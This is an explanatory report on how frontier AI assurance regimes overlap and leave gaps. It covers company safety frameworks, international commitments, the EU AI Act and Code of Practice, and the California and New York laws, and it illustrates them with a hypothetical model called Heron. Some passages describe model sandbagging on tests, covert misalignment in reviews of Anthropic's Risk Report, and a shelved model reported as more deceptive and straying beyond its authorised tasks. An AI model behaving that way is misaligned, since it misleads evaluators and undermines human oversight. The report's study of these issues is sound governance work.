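# Gaps Between Frontier AI Assurance Regimes and the Risks They Leave Uncovered

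## Which regimes check frontier AI, and how can a risk fall between them?

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. A few companies build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. People use them to write software, answer questions and, increasingly, carry out long tasks with little supervision. Some of these abilities are dangerous, since a model that can find flaws in a bank's software is useful to a thief as well as to the bank. Since 2023, companies and governments have drawn up several sets of rules, promises and tests, called assurance regimes, that aim to give outsiders grounds to believe a model's risks are acceptable. Different people wrote these regimes, with different powers and often for different stages of a model's life, so a risk can fall under several of them or under none.

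### Terms

An AI model is essentially a large collection of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model turns inputs, such as questions, into useful outputs. An AI system is a product that contains a model. A chatbot, for example, combines a model with a page to type into, standing instructions, and filters that block some answers. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on much less data than the original training. The result is a fine-tuned derivative, and anyone other than the original developer who fine-tunes a model is a downstream modifier.

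A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated steps. It turns the model into an agent, which can run code, look at the result and try again until the job is done. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. Elicitation is the attempt to bring out a model's full abilities with better prompts, tools, fine-tuning or more computing time. Evaluators try to do this because asking a question only once often leads them to underestimate the model. Internal deployment is the use of a model for real work inside the company that built it, whether or not the company releases it.

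The same model can do much more in one scaffold than in another, so a reassuring test result for the model is weak evidence about an agent that someone later builds from it.

### The regimes

The first checks on frontier AI were companies' own safety frameworks, which are published policies on which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do when a model reaches them. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve frameworks, the earliest from September 2023. Each company writes its own framework, binds only itself and can revise the text. Outsiders have no general way to enforce a framework, though California can now fine a large developer that breaks its own.

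Voluntary international commitments gather companies' promises into a common text. By METR's count, sixteen companies agreed at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. The newest text, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), is dated 9 November. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed it and promised shutdown mechanisms. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the call lacks enforcement power. These texts bind only those who sign them, and the only penalty for breaking them is damage to the signatory's reputation.

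The European Union has a binding law, the AI Act, and a voluntary guide to complying with part of it, the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice ("the Code"). Independent experts wrote the Code in a process that, according to Prović (2025) in *From Code to Compliance*, had more than 1,000 participants. It covers models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), or arithmetic steps. Duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a model or system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, plus xAI, which signed only the safety chapter. A provider that doesn't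 sign has the same duties under the Act and must show in another way that it meets them. Adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to the opening of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025).

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models and enforces the rules on them. Its powers to demand information, gain access to models and recall them began on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover.

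Government institutes test models but do not make rules. The two most relevant here, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), work with companies by agreement. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists CAISI agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, and describes the presidential order of June 2026 on access before release as voluntary. The experts who led the drafting of the Code said, in a statement printed with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, that the British institute has no regulation to enforce. An institute can warn a company or a minister, but these arrangements give it no power to stop a release.

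The last group consists of state statutes. California's SB 53 (archived in AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* share most of their definitions. Both bind developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and put the heavier duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. Only the Attorney General can sue under the Californian law, for up to $1 million per violation. New York's Attorney General will be able to seek $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones once the act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

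### One model, five stages

Heron is a hypothetical model. Early in 2027 a Californian company with $2 billion in yearly revenue trains it with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, enough to bring it under the AI Act and both state laws. Staff test Heron and lend a copy to the UK institute. From March the company's engineers use it to write code and run experiments for its successor. In June the company releases Heron in Europe and the United States. In August a security firm fine-tunes it on records of past break-ins, which makes it better at finding weak points and less likely to refuse. In October a web-hosting company puts the fine-tuned model into a scaffold, gives it the passwords to its customers' servers and lets it search for faults overnight.

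| Stage | Main duties that begin or fall due |
|---|---|
| Training and testing | The Code: short evaluations at points the company sets, and protection of the weights. State laws: a published safety framework. |
| Use inside the company | State laws: a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The Code: more short evaluations. |
| Public release | The Code: a full risk assessment, outside evaluators in most cases, and a Model Report to the AI Office. State laws: a public transparency report. |
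| Fine-tuning by a customer | The Code: Heron's maker updates its report if it has reason to think its case for safety no longer holds. |
| Use in an agent | The Code: the same duty to update, again on Heron's maker. |

The heaviest duties are due at release, and that date sets the deadline for much of the earlier testing. Under the Code, a company must finish the full assessment at least before placing the model on the market, which means first making it available in the EU. It must confirm its framework two weeks before that date. The AI Office should have the Model Report by the date of placement, although a company acting in good faith can have up to 15 more business days if it sends an interim version. California and New York tie their transparency reports to deployment, which both define as making a model available to a third party. CAISI's agreements are for testing before release.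 METR found that companies also typically evaluate models before deployment, though they do so during training and afterwards as well.

There are sensible reasons for this. Release is a public event with a date, and it gives a regulator leverage because the regulator can deny the company the customers it wants. For a long time, it was also when people outside the company first encountered the model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) disputes that the important choices still happen at release. It argues that a company using its best model for AI research is already deciding, out of outsiders' view, which products will exist and how soon. In Heron's case, this internal use covers everything the engineers do between March and June.

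### Four ways a gap can open

The simplest gap in scope occurs when a rule does not cover the case at all. Had the company used 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train Heron, the AI Act would presume systemic risk and neither state law would apply. Another gap in scope appears later, when Heron is built into an agent. The Code's recitals limit its relevance to providers of models "and not AI systems", so it does not cover the hosting company that built the agent. CSIS notes that SB 53 and RAISE put obligations only on model developers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) scored how far six regimes from several countries cover each of eight layers of an AI product, and four of the six scored zero at the agent layer. Its legal point about the AI Act does not depend on those scores, which are its own reading of the texts. An agent that chains several systems from several providers has no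 provider, in the Act's sense, for the chain as a whole.

A rule can cover the right model but apply too early or too late, depending on its trigger, the event that starts the duty. In April the AI Office has no Model Report on Heron, because none is due until June. By October it has one, but the report describes Heron without the August fine-tuning or the October passwords. The Code lists new tools, further training and new integrations among the grounds for an update. But the duty to update starts only when Heron's maker has reasonable grounds to believe that its earlier justification has failed, and the maker may never learn what the hosting company did.

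That points to gaps in information. The Code requires a signatory to document how others build its model into systems only "insofar as the Signatory is aware". It also requires evaluators to match the scaffolds and tools that the signatory plans for or knows of, so this safeguard covers only foreseeable uses. An institute with two weeks and a plain version of Heron could test it carefully and still describe a weaker model than the one the hosting company ends up running.

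The remaining kind of gap opens when one regime relies on checks that another has not done. In a modest example from the Code, a signatory can skip outside evaluation for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. A model already on the market before the Code's publication can serve as that reference, provided the company knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. For these older models, the Code relies on whatever checks the company chose to run at the time. If those checks were weak, so is the assurance for the new model, even though nobody has broken a rule. The possible harm is limited because the new model's scores on capability tests can exceed the old one's only slightly.

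Heron's agent shows how these gaps can combine. Suppose it wipes several hundred customers' data. Heron's maker had assessed a different version in June. The security firm had changed the model and published no framework because no rule in the table required it to. The hosting company had assumed that a model from a signatory of the Code had passed every test that mattered. Contract and liability law may determine who pays, but only after the loss.

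### Reliance, silence and deliberate exclusion

How to repair a gap depends on why it exists, rather than where it lies. One regime may rely on another, meaning that its text or practice leaves a matter to the other regime. The repair is then to make sure that the other regime does its part. A regime may also be silent, meaning that it does not address the matter at all, in which case an amendment or official guidance may be enough. In a deliberate exclusion, lawmakers or drafters considered the matter and chose to leave it out, so anyone who wants to undo the exclusion has to win an argument with its supporters.

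Reliance is easiest to show when one regime's text names the other. SB 53 allows California's Office of Emergency Services to designate a federal rule on incident reporting. A developer that declares its intent to follow the federal rule, and meets it, then satisfies the Californian one. California keeps some control, because failing to meet the federal rule then violates state law. Practice can also show reliance, for instance if a company gives an institute's test as its reason for releasing a model, or a regulator drops its own inquiry because of such a test. General statements about shared responsibility are not enough. In the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories of the Paris Call agree that no state, company or international organisation can manage all these risks alone, which acknowledges a division of labour but does not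 assign any of the work.

The best evidence that an exclusion is deliberate is an explicit carve-out or a drafting record. Both state laws provide that making a model available to someone mainly to develop or evaluate it is not deployment. California's legislators also wrote into SB 53 that they wished to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and that such companies may need further legislation. Drafting history can show that what looks like an oversight in the enacted law was a choice. CSIS found that a duty to use third-party evaluators was added to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed before the final version. The first version of RAISE contained a similar duty, which was dropped after fierce opposition.

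When lawmakers never considered a risk, they leave no record of deciding to exclude it, so we can only infer their silence from the absence of legal text, rejected drafts, guidance and settled practice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* finds no article in the AI Act on one system delegating authority to another. This looks like silence, but a deleted draft article on the subject would suggest that lawmakers left it out deliberately. Many real cases are a mix of the two. Lawmakers deliberately created the research exemptions that *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* examines, but they may never have considered where those exemptions end. The paper finds the line between exempt research and regulated deployment so blurred that a model in daily use inside a company might fall on either side.

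### The case for overlap, and for some gaps

Prović, who works at the AI Office but wrote in a personal capacity, argues that the diversity of regimes "may prove a strength" because they share goals but use different methods, and the differences let governments learn which risk assessments predict harm. Some of the overlap is also intentional. New York's act adds its duties to those under any other law, and SB 53 has a similar clause. If the AI Office misses something, a state official or an institute might catch it.

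That is reassuring only to the extent that the checks are independent. Heron's maker runs most of the evaluations itself. It reports the results to the AI Office, and it can satisfy both states by summarising its assessments in the technical document it publishes with the model anyway. If its evaluators failed to elicit some dangerous ability, the AI Office and both states would all be wrongly reassured. An institute that ran its own tests would add more assurance than another body that only read the company's results.

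Some gaps also exist for good reasons. If lending Heron to an evaluator counted as deployment, the company would have to publish its transparency report before the evaluator had any findings to include, and might well lend the model to fewer people. The experts behind the Code assumed that it would apply to only 5 to 15 providers, because they wanted its requirements to cover the most advanced models. Stricter bills have also been harder to pass. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and much more demanding bill, in 2024, and CSIS finds that across the states the modest bills have become law while the most demanding have failed. However, Illinois has since approved a frontier AI bill that requires third-party evaluation.

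## What do companies promise, and who checks that they keep to it?

Three companies' safety frameworks matter most, because those companies build the strongest models on the market. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has been at version 3.4 since July, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has been at version 3.1 since April. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is older, at version 2. All three set out roughly the same steps: the company chooses which risks to watch, sets thresholds, tests the model against them, adds safeguards and decides whether to proceed.

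### From risk to decision

The choice of risks already leaves a lot out. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. To join that list, a risk must be plausible, measurable and severe. It must also go beyond what people could do with the tools of 2021, and the harm must be immediate or impossible to repair. OpenAI calls a harm severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. By that measure, when Heron's agent wiped the data of several hundred customers, it did not do the kind of harm that OpenAI's framework exists to prevent.

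Google DeepMind has a longer list, which includes nuclear and radiological weapons, large-scale manipulation and misalignment (a model pursuing goals that its developer did not intend). Anthropic's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misalignment and automated research. Its current policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, although METR listed them among the risks in the version Anthropic used in 2025. Anthropic can still discuss them in its reports. Heron's maker would have had two misuse thresholds for skill at breaking into servers if it had copied OpenAI's list, and none if it had copied Anthropic's.

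Those two thresholds are called High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes the bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by running a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold is vaguer. A model reaches it by helping attackers enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Anthropic's weapons threshold is whether a model could significantly help someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree make and use a weapon. Honest testers could disagree about whether a model meets any of these thresholds.

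Tests can underestimate what a model can do, and some companies try to allow for this. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds that a model should reach before the real ones, and it tries to give the model suitable scaffolds and computing time during tests. OpenAI plans for sandbagging, in which a model does worse on a test than it could. Its testers should either find a way around the problem or assume a cautious upper bound for the model's ability. Only seven of the twelve frameworks METR compared have provisions on bringing out a model's full abilities.

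Companies set different requirements for models that reach a threshold. At OpenAI, a model rated High needs suitable security during development and safeguards before deployment. A model rated Critical also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI's rule is to "halt further development" until it has specified them. Google DeepMind requires safeguards against misuse only if people outside the company will have access to the model. It may also treat the public availability of similar models with weaker safeguards as a reason to release its own, since its model would then add little risk. This reasoning is reasonable for any single release, but if every developer follows it, the least careful one sets the standard for the rest.

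At OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the company's own people make the final decision, and no regulator or outside evaluator has a vote. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which the company's leaders can reject, and a committee of the board oversees them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The board and the trust must both approve if the decision relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose the risk anyway. Google DeepMind leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function", without saying who that is.

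### What starts a new assessment

| Company | Main triggers | Rules for use inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A Risk Report every three to six months. An extra analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. | An extra analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. |
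| OpenAI | Tests during development and before deployment, with the tracked risks measured at each "covered deployment". | Safeguards during development for a Critical model, and safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model rated High for cyber. |
| Google DeepMind | The first external deployment of a new frontier model. Later versions only if they are materially more capable and the gain could undermine the earlier case for accepting the risk. | Safeguards for high-risk internal use at the research and misalignment thresholds, but not at the misuse thresholds. |

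Anthropic is the only one of the three to base its system on a regular schedule. Scheduled reporting catches gradual changes that don't coincide with a release, such as staff relying on a model for more and more of their work. But a Risk Report can be several months old when a new model comes out, so the policy also needs extra analyses. The 30-day limit for internal models is weaker than it looks, because the 30 days start when Anthropic determines that the model is riskier, not when staff begin to use it.

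Google DeepMind requires a full assessment for a model's first external deployment, except in low-risk cases such as giving the model to a few trusted testers. Under that rule, Heron's maker could lend a copy to the UK institute without a full assessment, provided the maker's own governance body accepted the remaining risk. The full assessment would be due in June.

It is less clear whether the August fine-tuning would count as a trigger, because neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind mentions further training by a customer in its triggers. Heron's maker would have to learn of the change before it could update its assessment or describe the new use in its next periodic report. It might learn through monitoring after release, which Google DeepMind uses to update its assessments.

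OpenAI has since argued for an earlier trigger. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a risk is acceptable. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and is still working on a framework to codify the practice.

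### From Seoul to Paris

International commitments spread these frameworks more than they created them. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December. Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* dates its first version to 17 May 2024, the same month as the Seoul summit. At the summit, a much larger group of companies promised to publish their own.

Many of the twenty signatories had not published a framework by the end of 2025. At least eight were missing from METR's December 2025 list of published frameworks. This is a crude test of compliance, because a company passes it by publishing any framework.

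METR also found that all twelve documents describe safeguards for deployment and a process for updating the policy. Only nine set conditions for halting a deployment, and only eight set conditions for halting development. These counts don't measure whether companies kept to their policies. They also predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy, which changed its promise to pause.

The Paris Call of November 2026 has different signatories. *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*, a report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, gives the full list from a Canadian government announcement. The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed, as did the heads of ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four civil society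 groups also signed, and others can still join.

Only four of those ten companies (Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI) are among the twelve whose frameworks METR compared. Google and Meta did not sign, and neither did the United States or China, as Stanciuc reported. Amazon, Nvidia and xAI are not on the list either. The call therefore covers some smaller developers but not several of the largest, nor the two countries where most frontier models come from.

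Its promises are also hard to break, because the text sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. Signatories agree to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". Heron's maker could sign it, decide that outside testing was not appropriate for Heron, and remain in good standing. The Seoul promise to publish a framework was easier to check, because outsiders could count the frameworks that companies published.

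### What the companies leave to others

Companies are fairly open in their frameworks about what they will not do alone. Anthropic's policy sets out the company's own plans and a more demanding set of recommendations for the whole industry. The company says it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations "unilaterally". It argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

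Anthropic's published recommendations for the industry go well beyond its own plans in places. For a model that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop a new biological weapon, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that attackers would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether by using the model or by stealing its weights. It expects this to require protection against even well-funded attackers, with security at roughly the fourth level of a scale from the research institute RAND. Anthropic itself plans to extend protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more uses, identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon, and share policy proposals with governments.

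Anthropic proposes closing this gap through "governance of all relevant frontier AI developers by third parties", who would decide which companies must argue that their systems are safe and whether the arguments are good enough. Google DeepMind similarly says its safeguards would protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". Its promise to tell governments about danger is cautious. If a model reaches a critical threshold and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, the company aims to share relevant information with the authorities where that would help.

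OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger public institutions "to conduct pre-deployment evaluations" and for governments to require developers, hosting services, deployers and users "to secure the systems they control". In Heron's case, that requirement would apply to the hosting company that gave an agent its customers' passwords.

In these passages, the companies often rely on outside bodies or duties that do not yet exist in the form they describe. The AI Office can judge a company's safety case for models on the European market, but nobody can do so for every frontier developer. The institutes in Britain and the United States test models only when developers agree. OpenAI correctly identifies a gap when it says that deployers should have security duties, but its proposal does not impose any new duty on Heron's hosting company.

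### Who has checked

Companies first checked their own compliance. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and found four shortfalls, which Anthropic (2026) still lists on its page of past versions of the policy. It completed one round of evaluations three days late. Some tests lacked basic elicitation, such as prompting the model to reason step by step. The company also replaced some tests of autonomy without changing the policy that specified them, and in one area its tests were not designed to establish the sixfold safety margin the policy required.

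Anthropic judged that each of these posed minimal risk, and they do look minor on the evidence it gave. In three of the four cases, its response included changing the policy. It lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, clarified the wording to settle the question about the autonomy tests, and replaced the sixfold margin with informal estimates. There were arguments for this, since rushing can make tests worse. But no outside body had to agree that the rule was at fault rather than the company.

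Anthropic's current policy adds limited outside checks. About once a year, a third party will review whether the company followed its main procedures. This review focuses on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the reviewer can confirm that a Risk Report appeared on time without asking whether its conclusions are right. The policy requires full external review of the conclusions only when a report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and omits so much that outsiders could not judge the report. Anthropic decides whether a model has passed that threshold. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for a review in other cases.

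In October 2026, METR published a substantive review of the section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) on misalignment in high-stakes settings. The section argues that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July. One of its eight main claims is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, which would let them do harm unnoticed. It also claims that hidden, severe misalignment is very unlikely, and that Anthropic's safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from several kinds of misalignment.

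For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked solely from the company's internal version of the report, and they called the review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but they based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do, and much less on the company's safeguards or its alignment training, which aims to give models the intended goals.

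That reason may not hold for the next model. A model that cannot do much harm unnoticed is fairly safe even if its goals are wrong and its monitors are poor, but its successor may be able to do such harm. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that the company had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR's later review of a different section, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

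Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the October review or redacted any part of it. It did neither, and the reviewers reported making only minor changes after its feedback and none to their conclusions. When a critical review is published that the company could have vetoed, that is good evidence that the reviewers wrote freely. But if a company does veto a review, the public may never learn that it existed. Anthropic's policy sets a higher standard for full external reviews, allowing reviewers to publish anything that is not confidential. Jurkovic and colleagues expected different terms for future work.

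### When a rule costs something

OpenAI's experience with its Astra models in 2026 is better evidence that internal rules can constrain a company. In August, OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in an unreleased model called Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from 1 September, confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first.

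The framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused only the work that fell short of the new requirements. That may have complied with the rule, since the rating was still provisional in August and the rule allows work to resume once the company has specified the safeguards. But OpenAI wrote the rule, rated the model and decided what would satisfy the rule, so outsiders have to take its word that the pause was enough.

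In September OpenAI went further and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. In November, OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

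OpenAI took a real commercial loss by giving up a planned release in a competitive market, and no regulator is known to have ordered it to. This is evidence that safety frameworks are not only for show, but it is weaker evidence that the *written* framework constrained the company, because the Preparedness Framework's main thresholds concern a model's capabilities and GPT-6.1 Astra reportedly failed on its behaviour. The public can see that OpenAI has a standard for behaviour and was willing to lose a release over it, but not how strict that standard is or whether it will apply to the next model. The loss was also limited, because a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

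### Can a company rewrite its own rules?

Critics of safety frameworks object that a company can always change a promise that becomes inconvenient, and their best example is Anthropic. Its first policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research group. The February 2026 version replaced this with two narrower commitments. Anthropic now promises to delay if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and cannot make a strong case that the risk is contained. It also promises to delay if all its relevant competitors can make such a case and its own precautions fall short of theirs. It may still pause in other cases but has not promised to.

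Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework after Astra neared the Critical threshold. The timing looks bad, but the same report put the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of computing power, which suggests that the company is doing more than keeping up appearances. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the previous rewrite in 2025, complained that the sections on safeguards did not specify how sure the company must be that the safeguards work, so that the document "isn't much of a commitment". It also found the new structure more sensible than the old one and welcomed the document's attention to misalignment inside the company.

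Some rewriting is unavoidable, and a rule against all changes would have blocked this year's improvements along with the retreats. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research in both April and July 2026 because the earlier wording had proved hard to apply, and a threshold that nobody can measure would protect no one. Other changes this year gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust more power over external review. The July revision required Anthropic to disclose when it redacts a public report, but it also cut the guaranteed readership of the fully unredacted version from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees.

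Defenders of the frameworks reply that the promises are no longer purely voluntary. The Code requires signatories to have a framework, and SB 53 requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" one or face a fine. This is a substantial answer to the worry that developers will break their promises, but it does less to prevent weak promises, because SB 53 lets each developer define its own thresholds. The Code is somewhat stricter, since its risk tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached, but signatories still define the tiers themselves.

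Companies now also write separate documents for the law. OpenAI (2026) published one in May to cover the Californian law and the Code, and Anthropic's policy leaves legal requirements that exceed or differ from its own to other documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains that the company's voluntary Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on legal compute thresholds. The separation has some benefits, such as the legal document's coverage of harmful manipulation, which the Preparedness Framework neither tracks nor sets aside for further research. But the most demanding promises, such as halting development or submitting to outside review, may appear only in the voluntary document. If so, the company could withdraw them without changing the framework that California's Attorney General would most naturally enforce.

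## What do the EU Code and the US state laws require, and of whom?

Some of the promises in company frameworks are now legal duties. The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and California's SB 53 has applied to frontier developers since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Companies that follow the EU's Code must decide whether a model's risks are acceptable and hold the model back if they are not. California and New York mainly require companies to publish a plan, follow it and tell the truth about it.

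### The Act, the guidelines and the Code

Of the three European texts, only the Act is binding. It requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give information to the companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act describes these extra duties in a few general phrases, so a developer couldn't tell from the Act alone how much testing is enough.

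The European Commission has published guidelines on who owes these duties. It normally treats a model as general-purpose if training took more than 10^23 FLOP and the model can produce language, or turn text into images or video. The presumption of systemic risk starts at 10^25 FLOP. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed this threshold or will pass it. In the notice, the provider can argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. If the Commission rejects the argument, the extra duties apply from the moment the model passed the threshold.

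The guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will enforce the Act according to its own reading, and a company that relies on a different reading must be ready to defend it in court.

The Code describes how to carry out the duties. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, while its safety chapter is only for providers of models with systemic risk. A company that signs agrees to meet its duties by following the Code, but its signature does not prove that it has done so. The AI Office promised that, until August 2026, it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out all their commitments as acting in good faith. A company could therefore sign in 2025 with much of the work still to do.

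Signing the Code makes dealings with the regulator more predictable, because a signatory knows in advance which measures the AI Office expects. A company that doesn't sign has to devise its own measures and justify them to the Commission, which assesses whether they are adequate. The Act also requires the Commission to take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

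### Deciding whether to proceed

The central part of the safety chapter is the full assessment due before release, which runs as a cycle. The text, as the Future of Life Institute reproduces it, names four risks that every signatory must consider:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model
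- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

The company must also look for other risks, such as damage to critical infrastructure and the concentration of power. To count as systemic, a risk must be specific to the abilities of the most advanced models and have a significant impact on the EU market. The data loss that Heron's agent caused probably would not qualify, because a much weaker model with the same passwords could have done the same damage.

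For each risk, the signatory writes scenarios of how the harm could happen, gathers outside information, evaluates the model and estimates the harm's likelihood and severity. The Code calls for state-of-the-art evaluations, including open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. Its requirements for the estimate are looser, and the estimate can be a single label such as "moderate". This is realistic, since nobody has good statistics on catastrophes that have never happened, but it gives the AI Office little to check.

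Under Measure 4.1, the company then compares the results with the risk tiers it has defined in its framework. Each tier is a level of capability, and the framework also sets out the safeguards that each level calls for. The company must add a safety margin to allow for abilities that the tests missed, improvements after the tests, and safeguards that fail.

Suppose Heron's maker puts a model in its second cyber tier if it scores 60% on a set of simulated attacks, and Heron scores 54%. Heron would stay in the first tier, with only light safeguards, unless the maker applied a margin. If that margin were ten points, the maker would treat Heron as a second-tier model and add stronger safeguards before June. The margin could easily matter, because the security firm's fine-tuning in August will make Heron better at this kind of task.

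Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has found the risks acceptable. If it has not, or if it can foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable, it must add safeguards and repeat the cycle. Where necessary, it must also restrict the model, keep it off the market or recall it. SB 53 and RAISE contain no equivalent rule.

However, the Code lets each signatory set its own criteria for acceptable risk instead of setting a common level, and requires it to justify in writing how those criteria keep the risk acceptable. The case for this is that a limit written in 2025 might already be out of date, and that developers know their models best. But two signatories with equally dangerous models could reach opposite decisions while both following the procedure correctly. Protection then depends on whether the AI Office is willing and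 able to tell one of them that its criteria are too lax.

### What the AI Office sees

The AI Office learns of the decision through the Model Report. In it, the company must explain in detail why it considers the risks acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. For Heron, the list might include a customer fine-tuning the model on records of break-ins. If a listed condition occurs, the company has grounds to update the report, so a careful list makes later changes harder to dismiss as irrelevant.

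The report must also contain at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. These samples help readers interpret the scores. A low score on a hacking test could mean that the model can't hack, that it refused to try, or that one of its tools was broken, and readers can often tell which from the raw outputs. The company must also outline how it plans to improve the model over the following six months and whether other AI models will help with that work.

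The Code doesn't require a company to wait for the AI Office to reply, so the company can deliver the report and release the model on the same day. If the AI Office disagrees with the company's reasoning, people will probably already be using the model by the time it says so.

The AI Office should receive the report without redactions, except where national security laws that bind the company require them. For example, if an American developer used classified material to test a model's knowledge of weapons, US law might force it to leave out the results that European officials would most want to see.

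Signatories must update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. Heron's maker would have to update its report by December, but could skip this if Heron's abilities, tendencies and tools had not changed since June. It is debatable whether the maker could disregard the security firm's changes, because in the Code, "model" can refer to many versions, including fine-tuned ones.

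The public sees much less, because signatories must publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. California law gives the public a firmer right to a summary, but no state agency receives a document as detailed as the Model Report.

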